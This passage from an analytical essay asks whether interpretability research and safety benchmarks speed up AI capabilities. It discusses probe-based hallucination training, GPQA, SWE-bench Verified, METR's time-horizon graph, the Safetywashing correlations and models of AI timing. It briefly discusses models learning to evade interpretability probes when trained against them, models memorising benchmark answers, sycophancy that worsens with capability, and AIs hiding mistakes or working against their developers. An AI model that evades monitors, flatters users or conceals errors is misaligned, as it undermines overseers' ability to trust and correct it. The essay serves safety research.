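Another reply was that counting papers is misleading. If there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more makes little difference, but one workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable. If alignment is easy, the second point no longer applies, but the first still suggests that most capability gains from interpretability do little to speed up AI progress, because other improvements could replace them.

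### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to use interpretability more directly in training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the training data and try again, without seeing what the model is learning. He proposes "intentional design", which means finding out what each training example would teach the model and then choosing which parts it learns.

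His illustration is a text that solves a mathematics problem in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, which researchers or other models can label. For each feature *f* the company calculates

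score of *f* = average over tokens *t* of *a*(*t*) × [*d* · *g*(*t*)].

Here *a* is how active the feature is, *d* is its direction in the model's internal activity, and *g* is the gradient, which describes how training would change that activity. A large score means the example strongly affects that feature. In McGrath's example, the text affects features for pirate speech and arithmetic, but also for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

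Choosing what a model learns is harder than measuring it. McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate part of each update, fails because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. He says that other algorithms work, and that Goodfire's current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours. He acknowledges that the pirate problem is a toy example that developers could already solve in other ways.

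McGrath gives two purposes for this. The first is alignment, where a language model reads a written constitution and decides what the trained model should learn from each example. The second is faster learning from ordinary written feedback, which contains far more information than a single score. If this faster learning worked on large models, it would be a major general capability gain. It would use the same tools as the alignment work, and a developer could adopt them purely to save on training data.

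### A hallucination detector as a reward

Goodfire's first published test does something simpler than splitting up gradients. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false factual claims. They relied on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The method has four steps:

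1. Gemma answers questions from a set of about 20,000. A stronger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the factual claims and checks them with web search.
2. Probes learn to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.
3. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewards Gemma for high scores. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training can't raise its score just by rearranging its own internal activity.

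The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that reduction came from checking answers as the model wrote them. Inserting corrections into the text made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points. Fixing or withdrawing the flagged claims accounted for another 13. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and only that part would remain if a user ran the model without the probes. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by about 31%.

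The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The system corrected 22% of these, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Gemini supplied the training labels and judged the final results, so some of its mistakes could have gone unnoticed, although Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand.

Training hardly changed the model's general ability. On ten standard tests, the trained model's scores averaged 0.02 percentage points lower than the original's. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%, and the largest rise was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 26.3% to 27.3%. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, about what chance would produce. The trained model also made almost exactly as many factual claims as the original, so it hadn't become more cautious.

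The low cost matters more for capabilities. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. A cheap reward for tasks that a computer can't check automatically could extend reinforcement learning to much of what people want from AI. But the probes still needed expensive labels from Gemini, and they can only reward something the model already represents internally. Prasad and colleagues have shown this works for one behaviour in one medium-sized model.

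Other work from Goodfire comes closer to a general gain. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, mentions a project that separated the weights a model uses to memorise facts from those it uses for reasoning. Removing the memorisation weights improved performance on some reasoning tasks but made the model worse at recalling facts. The project also edited a finished model rather than guiding its training.

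### Whether frontier developers will use it

McGrath said in the interview that developers should not yet use these methods to train a frontier model, because Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a final test for hidden problems and he didn't want to spoil that test. Balsam said he wouldn't recommend using the methods to make a model less deceptive, and that Goodfire was concentrating on problems such as hallucination, where the stakes are low and it can measure the results carefully. Critics object that training against an interpretability signal eventually teaches a model to evade it, although in Goodfire's experiment the model became incoherent before the probe stopped working. In his essay, McGrath suggests using lightweight interpretability tools during training and different, more thorough ones for the final test, but he describes this as hypothetical.

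The company's caution therefore depends on alignment being difficult enough to need such a test. If developers become convinced that alignment is easy, they will have less reason to protect the test and more reason to use the tools to improve their products. If alignment is in fact easy, that could bring the capability gains forward when they have the least safety benefit.

The need for revenue could have the same effect. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in early 2026, and the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said it would need much more revenue to justify this. Critics doubt it can earn that much without selling to frontier developers or being bought by one. McGrath has replied that those developers would make terrible customers, because each would demand exclusive rights and could easily build the technology itself, but he hasn't ruled out selling to them. He has also said it could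 make sense to sell methods that help with alignment and add a small, limited amount of capability. He gave reducing hallucinations and learning from written feedback as possible examples.

### How large the effect has been

The hybrids give a rough upper estimate of the acceleration from interpretability as a source of design ideas. Reaching the same prediction error with 35% fewer tokens is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The MMLU result gives 1/0.51, or about 2. If ordinary progress is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation each year, those gains equal 68 and 107 days of progress. If 95% of this would have happened at about the same time without interpretability research, the net acceleration is three to five days, before accounting for overhang.

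The 95% is a guess, but a much lower figure would be hard to defend, because the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid builds on older work and engineers had an obvious commercial reason to make long texts cheaper to process. The estimate also depends on whether a gain measured at 7 billion parameters carries over to the largest models and whether their developers use hybrids. The models whose designers directly credited interpretability had at most 3 billion parameters.

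Using interpretability tools in training produced approximately no measured gain in general capability in a model with 12 billion parameters. It did make the model more reliable, reducing hallucinations by 10% through training alone and by 58% with the whole system running. Reliability can still speed up AI development by making products easier to sell, as it did for ChatGPT, but a company would first have to put the method into a widely used product.

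## Safety evaluations used as targets for improvement

Goodfire's researchers ran ten standard tests to check that their hallucination training hadn't damaged Gemma's general ability. One of those tests, GPQA, began as a tool for safety research. A safety evaluation only measures a model, but developers and investors can respond to it in ways that speed up capabilities:

- Developers treat the score as a public target and choose training methods that raise it.
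- They turn the test's tasks or software into training environments.
- They build products using the techniques that testers developed to get the best performance from a model.
- Published results attract money and attention to AI.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023 for experiments on scalable oversight, in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. These experiments need questions that the supervisor can't answer but the experimenter can grade. Rein's team hoped the experiments would help experts "reliably get truthful information" from systems that surpass human abilities, in a passage that Ren and colleagues quote in *Safetywashing*.

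Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes identified in retrospect. GPT-4 scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

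Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. The first four scores below come from the research group Epoch AI, and the last two from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

| Model | Release | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
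| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96% |

The last two models got about nine and seven questions wrong, so the test now barely separates the best models. Vals AI no longer runs it on new releases, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test as a legacy evaluation.

GPQA became a standard capability score, and Epoch AI compared leading developers' self-reported scores with its own runs. Scores rose, but this doesn't show that GPQA made models better, because models also improved greatly at mathematics and programming over the same years. A developer that had never looked at GPQA would probably have seen much the same rise. GPQA contributed only to the extent that it led developers to choose better training methods than they would have chosen using other tests.

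The high scores may make GPQA more useful for its original purpose. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better on these questions than the non-experts who were supposed to supervise it. Researchers now have models that know much more than those non-experts.

### SWE-bench Verified

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented the benchmark as part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a system for tracking catastrophic risks. OpenAI wanted to know how well models could act without human help, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

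The benchmark is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, which other researchers had released in 2023. Each task comes from a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and edits the code. The edited code must then pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. The tests that failed before the original fix and passed afterwards show whether the model has solved the problem. The tests that passed both before and after show whether it has broken anything else.

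Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, the model had to produce a warning with exactly the same wording as the original fix, although the description didn't mention a warning. OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 tasks, with three people per task, and removed any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI took the final 500 from the rest.

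With the best open-source scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps), GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The original benchmark had therefore made models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were.

The same correction made the benchmark more useful for advertising a coding product. SWE-bench publishes a leaderboard that ranks many kinds of coding system. OpenAI wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that reporting the score had become standard in frontier model releases. A high score, which OpenAI treated as a warning sign in its risk framework, was also a selling point in a product launch.

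The best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, but by then OpenAI doubted what the benchmark measured. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%.

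Models had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

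The part of the increase that came from exposure isn't capability spillover, because remembering an old fix doesn't help a model solve a new problem. But exposure did make the benchmark worse for assessing risk, since it could lead OpenAI to overestimate how well a model works alone.

### Using evaluations for training

A test with automatic scoring is already close to a training environment. A SWE-bench task, for example, has a starting point, an instruction and an automatic check. To use it for reinforcement learning, a developer could reward the model whenever its code passes the check. Five hundred tasks is a small training set, but developers can make more in the same way from any project with a public record of problems and fixes.

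The exposure that OpenAI found is weaker evidence of this kind of spillover than it may seem, because the original fixes were on the public internet, where developers collect much of their training data. Models would probably have learned from many of them even if nobody had built the benchmark. OpenAI's findings also don't show that any developer deliberately trained on the tasks.

Safety organisations share software as well as tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, in May 2024, and a companion collection now has more than 200 ready-made tests. According to AISI, the safety organisation Apollo Research replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. AISI has since released a guide to the surrounding infrastructure, such as secure places to run untrusted code and ways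 to test many models at once.

All of these uses are for evaluation. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* comes closer to training, since it shows how to run Inspect on agents in OpenEnv, a library of environments where agents can act. The example only scores the agent, but a developer could use a similar score to train it. But frontier companies already have their own systems for large-scale reinforcement learning, so Inspect probably saves them much less work than it saves a small safety group.

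METR has also published a standard format that makes its tasks easier for others to use. This helps other evaluators and would also help anyone who wanted to train on the tasks. METR keeps many of its tasks private, mainly to keep its measurements valid, which also makes it harder for developers to train on them.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model during a test, through prompting, tools or further training. A tester who does it badly may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on an easier version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A tester using the first scaffold would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do.

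A safety team therefore has good reason to search for better scaffolds, which could also improve a commercial product. In OpenAI's example, however, developers outside the safety team had built the better scaffolds, and OpenAI used their results to argue that risk assessments must allow for such improvements.

METR, then called ARC Evals, was cautious about this in 2023. Its account of testing GPT-4 and Claude left out transcripts and details of the agents it had built. Paul Christiano, who had encouraged the project from the start, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that METR should eventually share much more. The team had asked him to write the essay, but he spoke only for himself.

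Christiano doubted that general elicitation techniques depend much on any one group. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it did better when it reasoned step by step. Other developers had likewise built and explored agent-making tools several times. He expected such general techniques to matter less than the detailed work of making AI useful in a particular business.

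He was also unsure whether speeding up agents was bad, because an agent that works through steps people can read seemed safer to him than a larger model that does everything internally. He guessed that a day gained by improving agents would slow later progress by half a day, because it would use up easy improvements, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. This later slowdown would still reduce the net acceleration if alignment is easy, but readable steps would then have less benefit.

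### The time-horizon graph

METR's best-known result is its graph of task horizons, which shows AI agents completing longer and longer tasks. METR says it publishes such research to help the public, governments and companies make informed decisions. In *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a contributor to METR's tasks argues that the graph has also become an argument for investment. The contributor is now less proud of having worked on such evaluations.

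The essay's best evidence comes from Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who cited METR's measurements in January 2026 and called the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". The essay compares METR's graph to Moore's law, chip-company founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies invested enough to keep up with the curve.

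The author believes AI companies now aim for longer time horizons in the same way, but gives no evidence. One reader objected that METR didn't publish the graph until March 2025, so it couldn't have caused earlier progress.

A METR employee, speaking personally, has answered a similar criticism of METR's time-horizon graph. The employee argued that if the graph mainly encouraged companies to build more autonomous AI, those companies would be asking METR how to do it, business customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and company plans would include time-horizon targets. The employee thought AI companies already believed that AI might soon automate its own development, while the public didn't, so the public learned more from the graph. METR had also tried to limit the hype by not publishing a leaderboard or colouring the results by company. A commenter at one of the companies agreed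 that it cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark.

Both have an interest in the answer, but the METR employee's signs are specific enough for a critic to look for, and *Measuring is not enough anymore* reports none of them. Grady and Huang's article shows that investors noticed the graph, but not how much extra money they invested because of it. Large technology companies also pay for much of the AI build-out from their own revenue and were already committed to it.

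Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. One of his reasons was that people who build models already have a good idea of what they can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. But he was thinking mainly about the risk of AI taking over. If alignment is easy, the benefits are smaller because there is less danger to warn people about, and the harm is smaller because people need less time to prepare. His ratio therefore can't be applied directly to that case, where the main benefit would be helping governments and workers prepare for misuse and automation.

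### How many safety tests measure capability

Ren and colleagues investigated whether other safety benchmarks resemble GPQA. They compared benchmark scores across dozens of models, in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and tests of mathematics. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
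2. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is that test's weight, the model's capabilities score is Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by their score on each safety benchmark, reversing some of the benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

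The capabilities score alone accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model.

To compare the rankings they used Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones give −100%. With five models, swapping two neighbours gives 90%.

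The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The results below are for chat models.

| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
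| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering difficult science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

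Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capabilities. Scores on many also closely followed the amount of computation that developers used in training. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical, but they didn't behave more ethically in games and were more likely to flatter users. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may generally measure capability more than tests of behaviour do, but warn against assuming this without checking.

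Two measures of the same safety property can correlate very differently with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation between calibration and accuracy across chat models was 95.5% when they measured calibration with the Brier score, but 20.1% when they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

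This is because the Brier score combines this gap with a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model's answer is correct. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a better score. A benchmark designer can avoid rewarding accuracy by leaving out the second term.

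### What a high correlation means

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer under pressure to improve it can easily do so by training a larger model, without solving a separate safety problem. A high correlation between the score and capabilities therefore suggests that optimising the benchmark will mostly improve capabilities.

A correlation between safety and capability scores across different models doesn't prove that improving one model's safety score will also make it more capable. For chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 56.7% correlation between capabilities and scores on HaluEval, a test of recognising hallucinations. Goodfire trained Gemma to hallucinate less, and the model's average score on Goodfire's capability tests barely changed. The two projects measured hallucination differently, but Goodfire's result shows that developers can sometimes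 improve a property that correlates with capabilities without also improving capabilities.

A reader of *Safetywashing* also objected that newer models are more capable but have usually had more safety training too, so the two kinds of score could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and depend on which models and tests researchers choose.

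Among base models, which have had little or no safety training, the correlation with capabilities was still 80.4% for GPQA and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so safety training can't explain most of the correlation on those two tests. Safety training could still matter for tests of behaviour that developers train directly. For example, if companies began removing knowledge about weapons from their most capable models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could become positive.

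If alignment is easy, a high correlation between safety scores and general capability weakens the case for a project, because it suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, even without dedicated safety work. The negative correlation for sycophancy is evidence against the view that models become safer by default, since sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. But these measurements used openly available models from 2024 and earlier, so researchers would need to repeat them on current models before relying on them.

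### What the safety-made tests added

Developers need tests whether or not safety researchers provide them. OpenAI now invests in private benchmarks, partly because models can learn the answers to public ones. Artificial Analysis lists GPQA Diamond as one of 14 retired evaluations and uses newer science tests in its place. Without GPQA, developers would probably have adopted another difficult science test within months.

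SWE-bench Verified is even easier to replace, because the original SWE-bench already existed. OpenAI's safety work added fairer tasks and more reliable software for running them. The fairer tasks mattered a lot for risk assessment, which depends on how capable a model really is, but less for product development, where engineers mainly need to know which of two models is better. GPT-4o scored too low on the original benchmark, but a clearly better model would still have scored higher.

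Suppose the improved benchmark made research on coding models 1% more productive from August 2024 to February 2026, and other tests would have provided 80% of that gain anyway. The benchmark would then have brought coding capabilities forward by about one day. Both percentages are guesses. If other tests would still have provided 80% of the gain, the benchmark would have had to make research over 6% more productive to bring capabilities forward by a week.

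Companies have less commercial reason to build tests for problems that customers rarely notice, such as a model hiding its mistakes or working against its developer, so safety researchers are harder to replace in building them. These tests also seem less likely to speed up capabilities if more capable models don't score higher on them, as with tests for sycophancy.

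## Whether earlier AI is a cost when misalignment is unlikely

A training method that brings capabilities forward by a few weeks does harm only if it is worse for advanced AI to arrive sooner. The relevant quantity is the expected value lost if it arrives one year earlier, which is negative if earlier is better. This loss is almost certainly positive if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy, the usual reason for expecting a loss no longer applies, and people who agree on most of the facts can still disagree about whether earlier is better or worse.

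### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, has explained why time is scarce if alignment is hard. In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help, because the steps within each piece must be done in order. If advanced AI is 26 years away, a project that cuts this to 24 makes it impossible to finish in time, even if the project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

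Soares is thinking mainly of theory, where a field may have to train a generation in half-right concepts before anyone can see what is wrong with them. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people, and he suspects that researchers who defend work that also advances capabilities mostly make this second kind of progress. He therefore rejects the defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities.

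The argument depends on the longest piece of alignment work taking 25 years. If it took two years, losing two of the 26 would still leave plenty of time. If models are safe by default, or existing techniques are enough, there is no such piece. The exception is a world in which companies do the alignment work for profit, because they still have to finish it before they need it. Speeding up capabilities without speeding up that work could make alignment harder in that world.

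### When waiting costs more than it saves

Even in a hard world, waiting has a cost, because something else may go wrong in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the two dangers. Each year without superintelligent AI carries a small chance *r* that a nuclear war, a pandemic or some other disaster destroys humanity. Deploying the AI carries a one-off risk *P*, which safety work reduces at a rate *k*, and successful deployment ends the background danger. If humanity deploys at time *T*, its chance of coming through is

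e^(−*rT*) × (1 − *P*).

Waiting a little longer costs *r*(1 − *P*) a year in background risk and saves *kP* a year in AI risk. The two are equal, and survival is most likely, when

*P* = *r* / (*k* + *r*).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, the break-even AI risk is about 1%. Waiting reduces total risk when the AI risk is above that level and increases it when the AI risk is below.

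| AI risk if deployed now | AI risk avoided by waiting a year | Background risk from waiting | Net change in chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 0.08 points | +1.92 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | +0.4 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | About 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | −0.09 points |

On these figures, a year's delay goes from a benefit to a loss as alignment gets easier. The loss is never more than a tenth of a percentage point, while the benefit is nearly two percentage points in the hardest case shown.

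Binder points out that a government fearing for its own survival would use a higher *r* and accept more risk than humanity should. If it put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%, the rule would let it deploy at a risk of 9%. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5% could then make a disaster more likely, because the government would go ahead when the rest of the world would still be better off waiting.

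Earlier AI can be worse even when alignment is easy, because *P* covers everything that deployment could do to ruin the future, and misalignment is only one part of it. For example, perfectly obedient AI could help a small group seize a country. If the chance of that is 5% and falls by 10% a year as institutions prepare, waiting is better under the rule even though alignment is trivial. The model also assigns the same value to every future that avoids disaster, so it leaves out the harm from an acceleration that leaves humanity alive but worse governed.

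### Counting only the people alive now

Delay looks much worse to someone who also counts ordinary deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts a person-affecting stance, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

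He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would still be 33%.

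His next model lets people wait for safety work. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Someone alive today can then expect to live for

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*) / *m*₁

more years if the launch comes after *t* years. The first part is time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when

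*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

This is nearly Binder's rule with ordinary death in place of extinction. Because ordinary death is so much more common, the acceptable risk rises from 1% to 19%. The best delays differ accordingly, if AI risk falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year:

| AI risk at the start | Best delay for humanity's survival (Binder's rule) | Best delay for the life expectancy of people alive now (Bostrom's rule) |
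|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | None |
| 5% | 16 years | None |
| 20% | 30 years | 3–4 months |
| 50% | 39 years | 9–10 years |

Bostrom reports the same pattern across a wide range of assumptions. When the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is best, unless safety is improving so fast that waiting a couple of months would make a real difference. Long waits are best only if the risk starts very high and falls neither too fast nor too slowly.

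If alignment is easy, the model implies that a year's delay gives the average person a 2.5% chance of missing 1,400 years of life. That is an expected loss of 35 years, or 34 after subtracting the year lived while waiting, so each week of delay loses the average person 34 weeks of life. This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If life expectancy after the launch were 60 years, a week's delay would lose them half a week.

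The model also overestimates the harm from short delays. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first few years. The actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.7% of the population. Research projects change the timing of AI by days or weeks, so the current death rate is the better one to use, and it lowers the acceptable AI risk from 19% to about 6%. Waiting is still harmful on balance if alignment is easy, but the harm is less than a third of what the model implies.

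Starting sooner would still help even though new treatments would take years to reach everyone, because if the whole process begins a week earlier, it also ends a week earlier. The benefit shrinks only if something other than AI sets the pace, such as how quickly countries can build factories and clinics.

In some variations on the model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a sufficiently capable system from any deliberate pause before deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to speed up the first stage and then pause for months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Alignment research that improves today's models speeds up that first stage. But the policy requires somebody to pause at the end, and he notes that the leading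 developer is only a few months ahead, so a funder can't assume that time gained now will be spent on careful testing later.

Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any policy by itself. It leaves out future generations and more exotic considerations, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret military projects, oppressive enforcement and a permanent ban. Most of these don't apply to a funder who turns down a research proposal, because a rejection slows AI slightly without a law or a treaty. Overhang and longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI could still apply.

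Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reaches a similar view without a model. He supports acceleration largely because it would bring billions of people alive today benefits such as faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. He also says that people almost never demand a billion-year justification for decisions outside AI. Anthropic expects that its alignment work would speed up beneficial uses of AI in an optimistic scenario, which also fits this side of the argument.

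### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whom he cares about. He also objects that it counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. He expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

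Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the choice to a taxi ride. The driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and the two family members with you. Any sane passenger would refuse. But the comparison assumes that going faster adds a risk of death. If alignment is easy, that risk may be zero or close to it, and the passengers would then lose five minutes for nothing by refusing. His point about consent depends less on this risk. People can reasonably object to a complete transformation of their society even if nobody dies, and they have less time to have a say if AI arrives earlier.

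Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live, but left it out because the paper was already so long.

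A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much concern for future generations matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If AI risk is close to zero, this sacrifice would justify a delay of a little over four years under Bostrom's formula. A single alignment project could plausibly bring AI forward by only a small fraction of that time, so even modest concern for the future could change someone's mind about whether earlier AI is a cost, if delay helped future generations.

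Other readers argued that better anti-ageing medicine or brain preservation could save many of the same lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a later launch more attractive. Another reader pointed out that death is not the worst possible outcome, since powerful people might align AI to themselves and then dominate everyone else forever. Most objections to the paper are weaker if alignment is easy, but this one is stronger, because such a plan works only if the AI reliably follows instructions.

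From the impersonal perspective, delay itself does very little harm. If civilisation could last a million years, starting its best period a year late wastes about a millionth of it. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which concludes that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If alignment is easy, delay can't do this by preventing misalignment, so the case for it depends on whether it reduces other dangers or leads to a better future.

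### Harms that don't need misaligned AI

Häggström lists the dangers other than misalignment that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed in a 2026 essay: misuse, concentrated power, disruption of the labour market and unforeseen problems. The harm from AI coming sooner depends on whether it makes these dangers worse, which is a separate question from how bad they are.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers. Aligning the agent more closely with its user wouldn't necessarily protect the hospital, since the user is the criminal. Earlier AI makes the damage worse if the hospital would have used the extra time to prepare, for example by spending a year replacing its old software. If the hospital would have done nothing until someone attacked it, earlier AI only makes the same damage happen sooner.

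Soares applied his distinction between parallel and sequential work only to alignment, but it is also useful for thinking about defences against AI-enabled threats. AI can speed up some defences, such as finding and fixing flaws in software, so those may arrive sooner along with the attacks. Earlier AI does the most damage where it speeds up the threat but the defence depends on steps that extra labour can't speed up. Legislators have to notice a problem before they can write a law, courts have to wait for cases, and a treaty has to wait for its slowest signatory.

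The harm from job losses also depends on whether automation only comes earlier or also happens faster. If the whole schedule moves forward by a week, each affected worker loses a week's wages, and customers get cheaper services a week sooner. This loss matters to the worker but is small overall, and the change is no more sudden. Compressing ten years of automation into five is much worse, because twice as many people need new work at any one time. Spillover from alignment research mostly shifts the schedule if it is a one-off improvement, but it can compress the schedule if it causes a lasting increase in investment or competition.

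### Is the future better if AI arrives later?

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, contains rare numerical estimates of how the timing of AI affects the future when AI doesn't take over. That condition makes them unusually relevant if alignment is easy. The paper compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance that civilisation would clear each of four hurdles, given that it had cleared the earlier ones.

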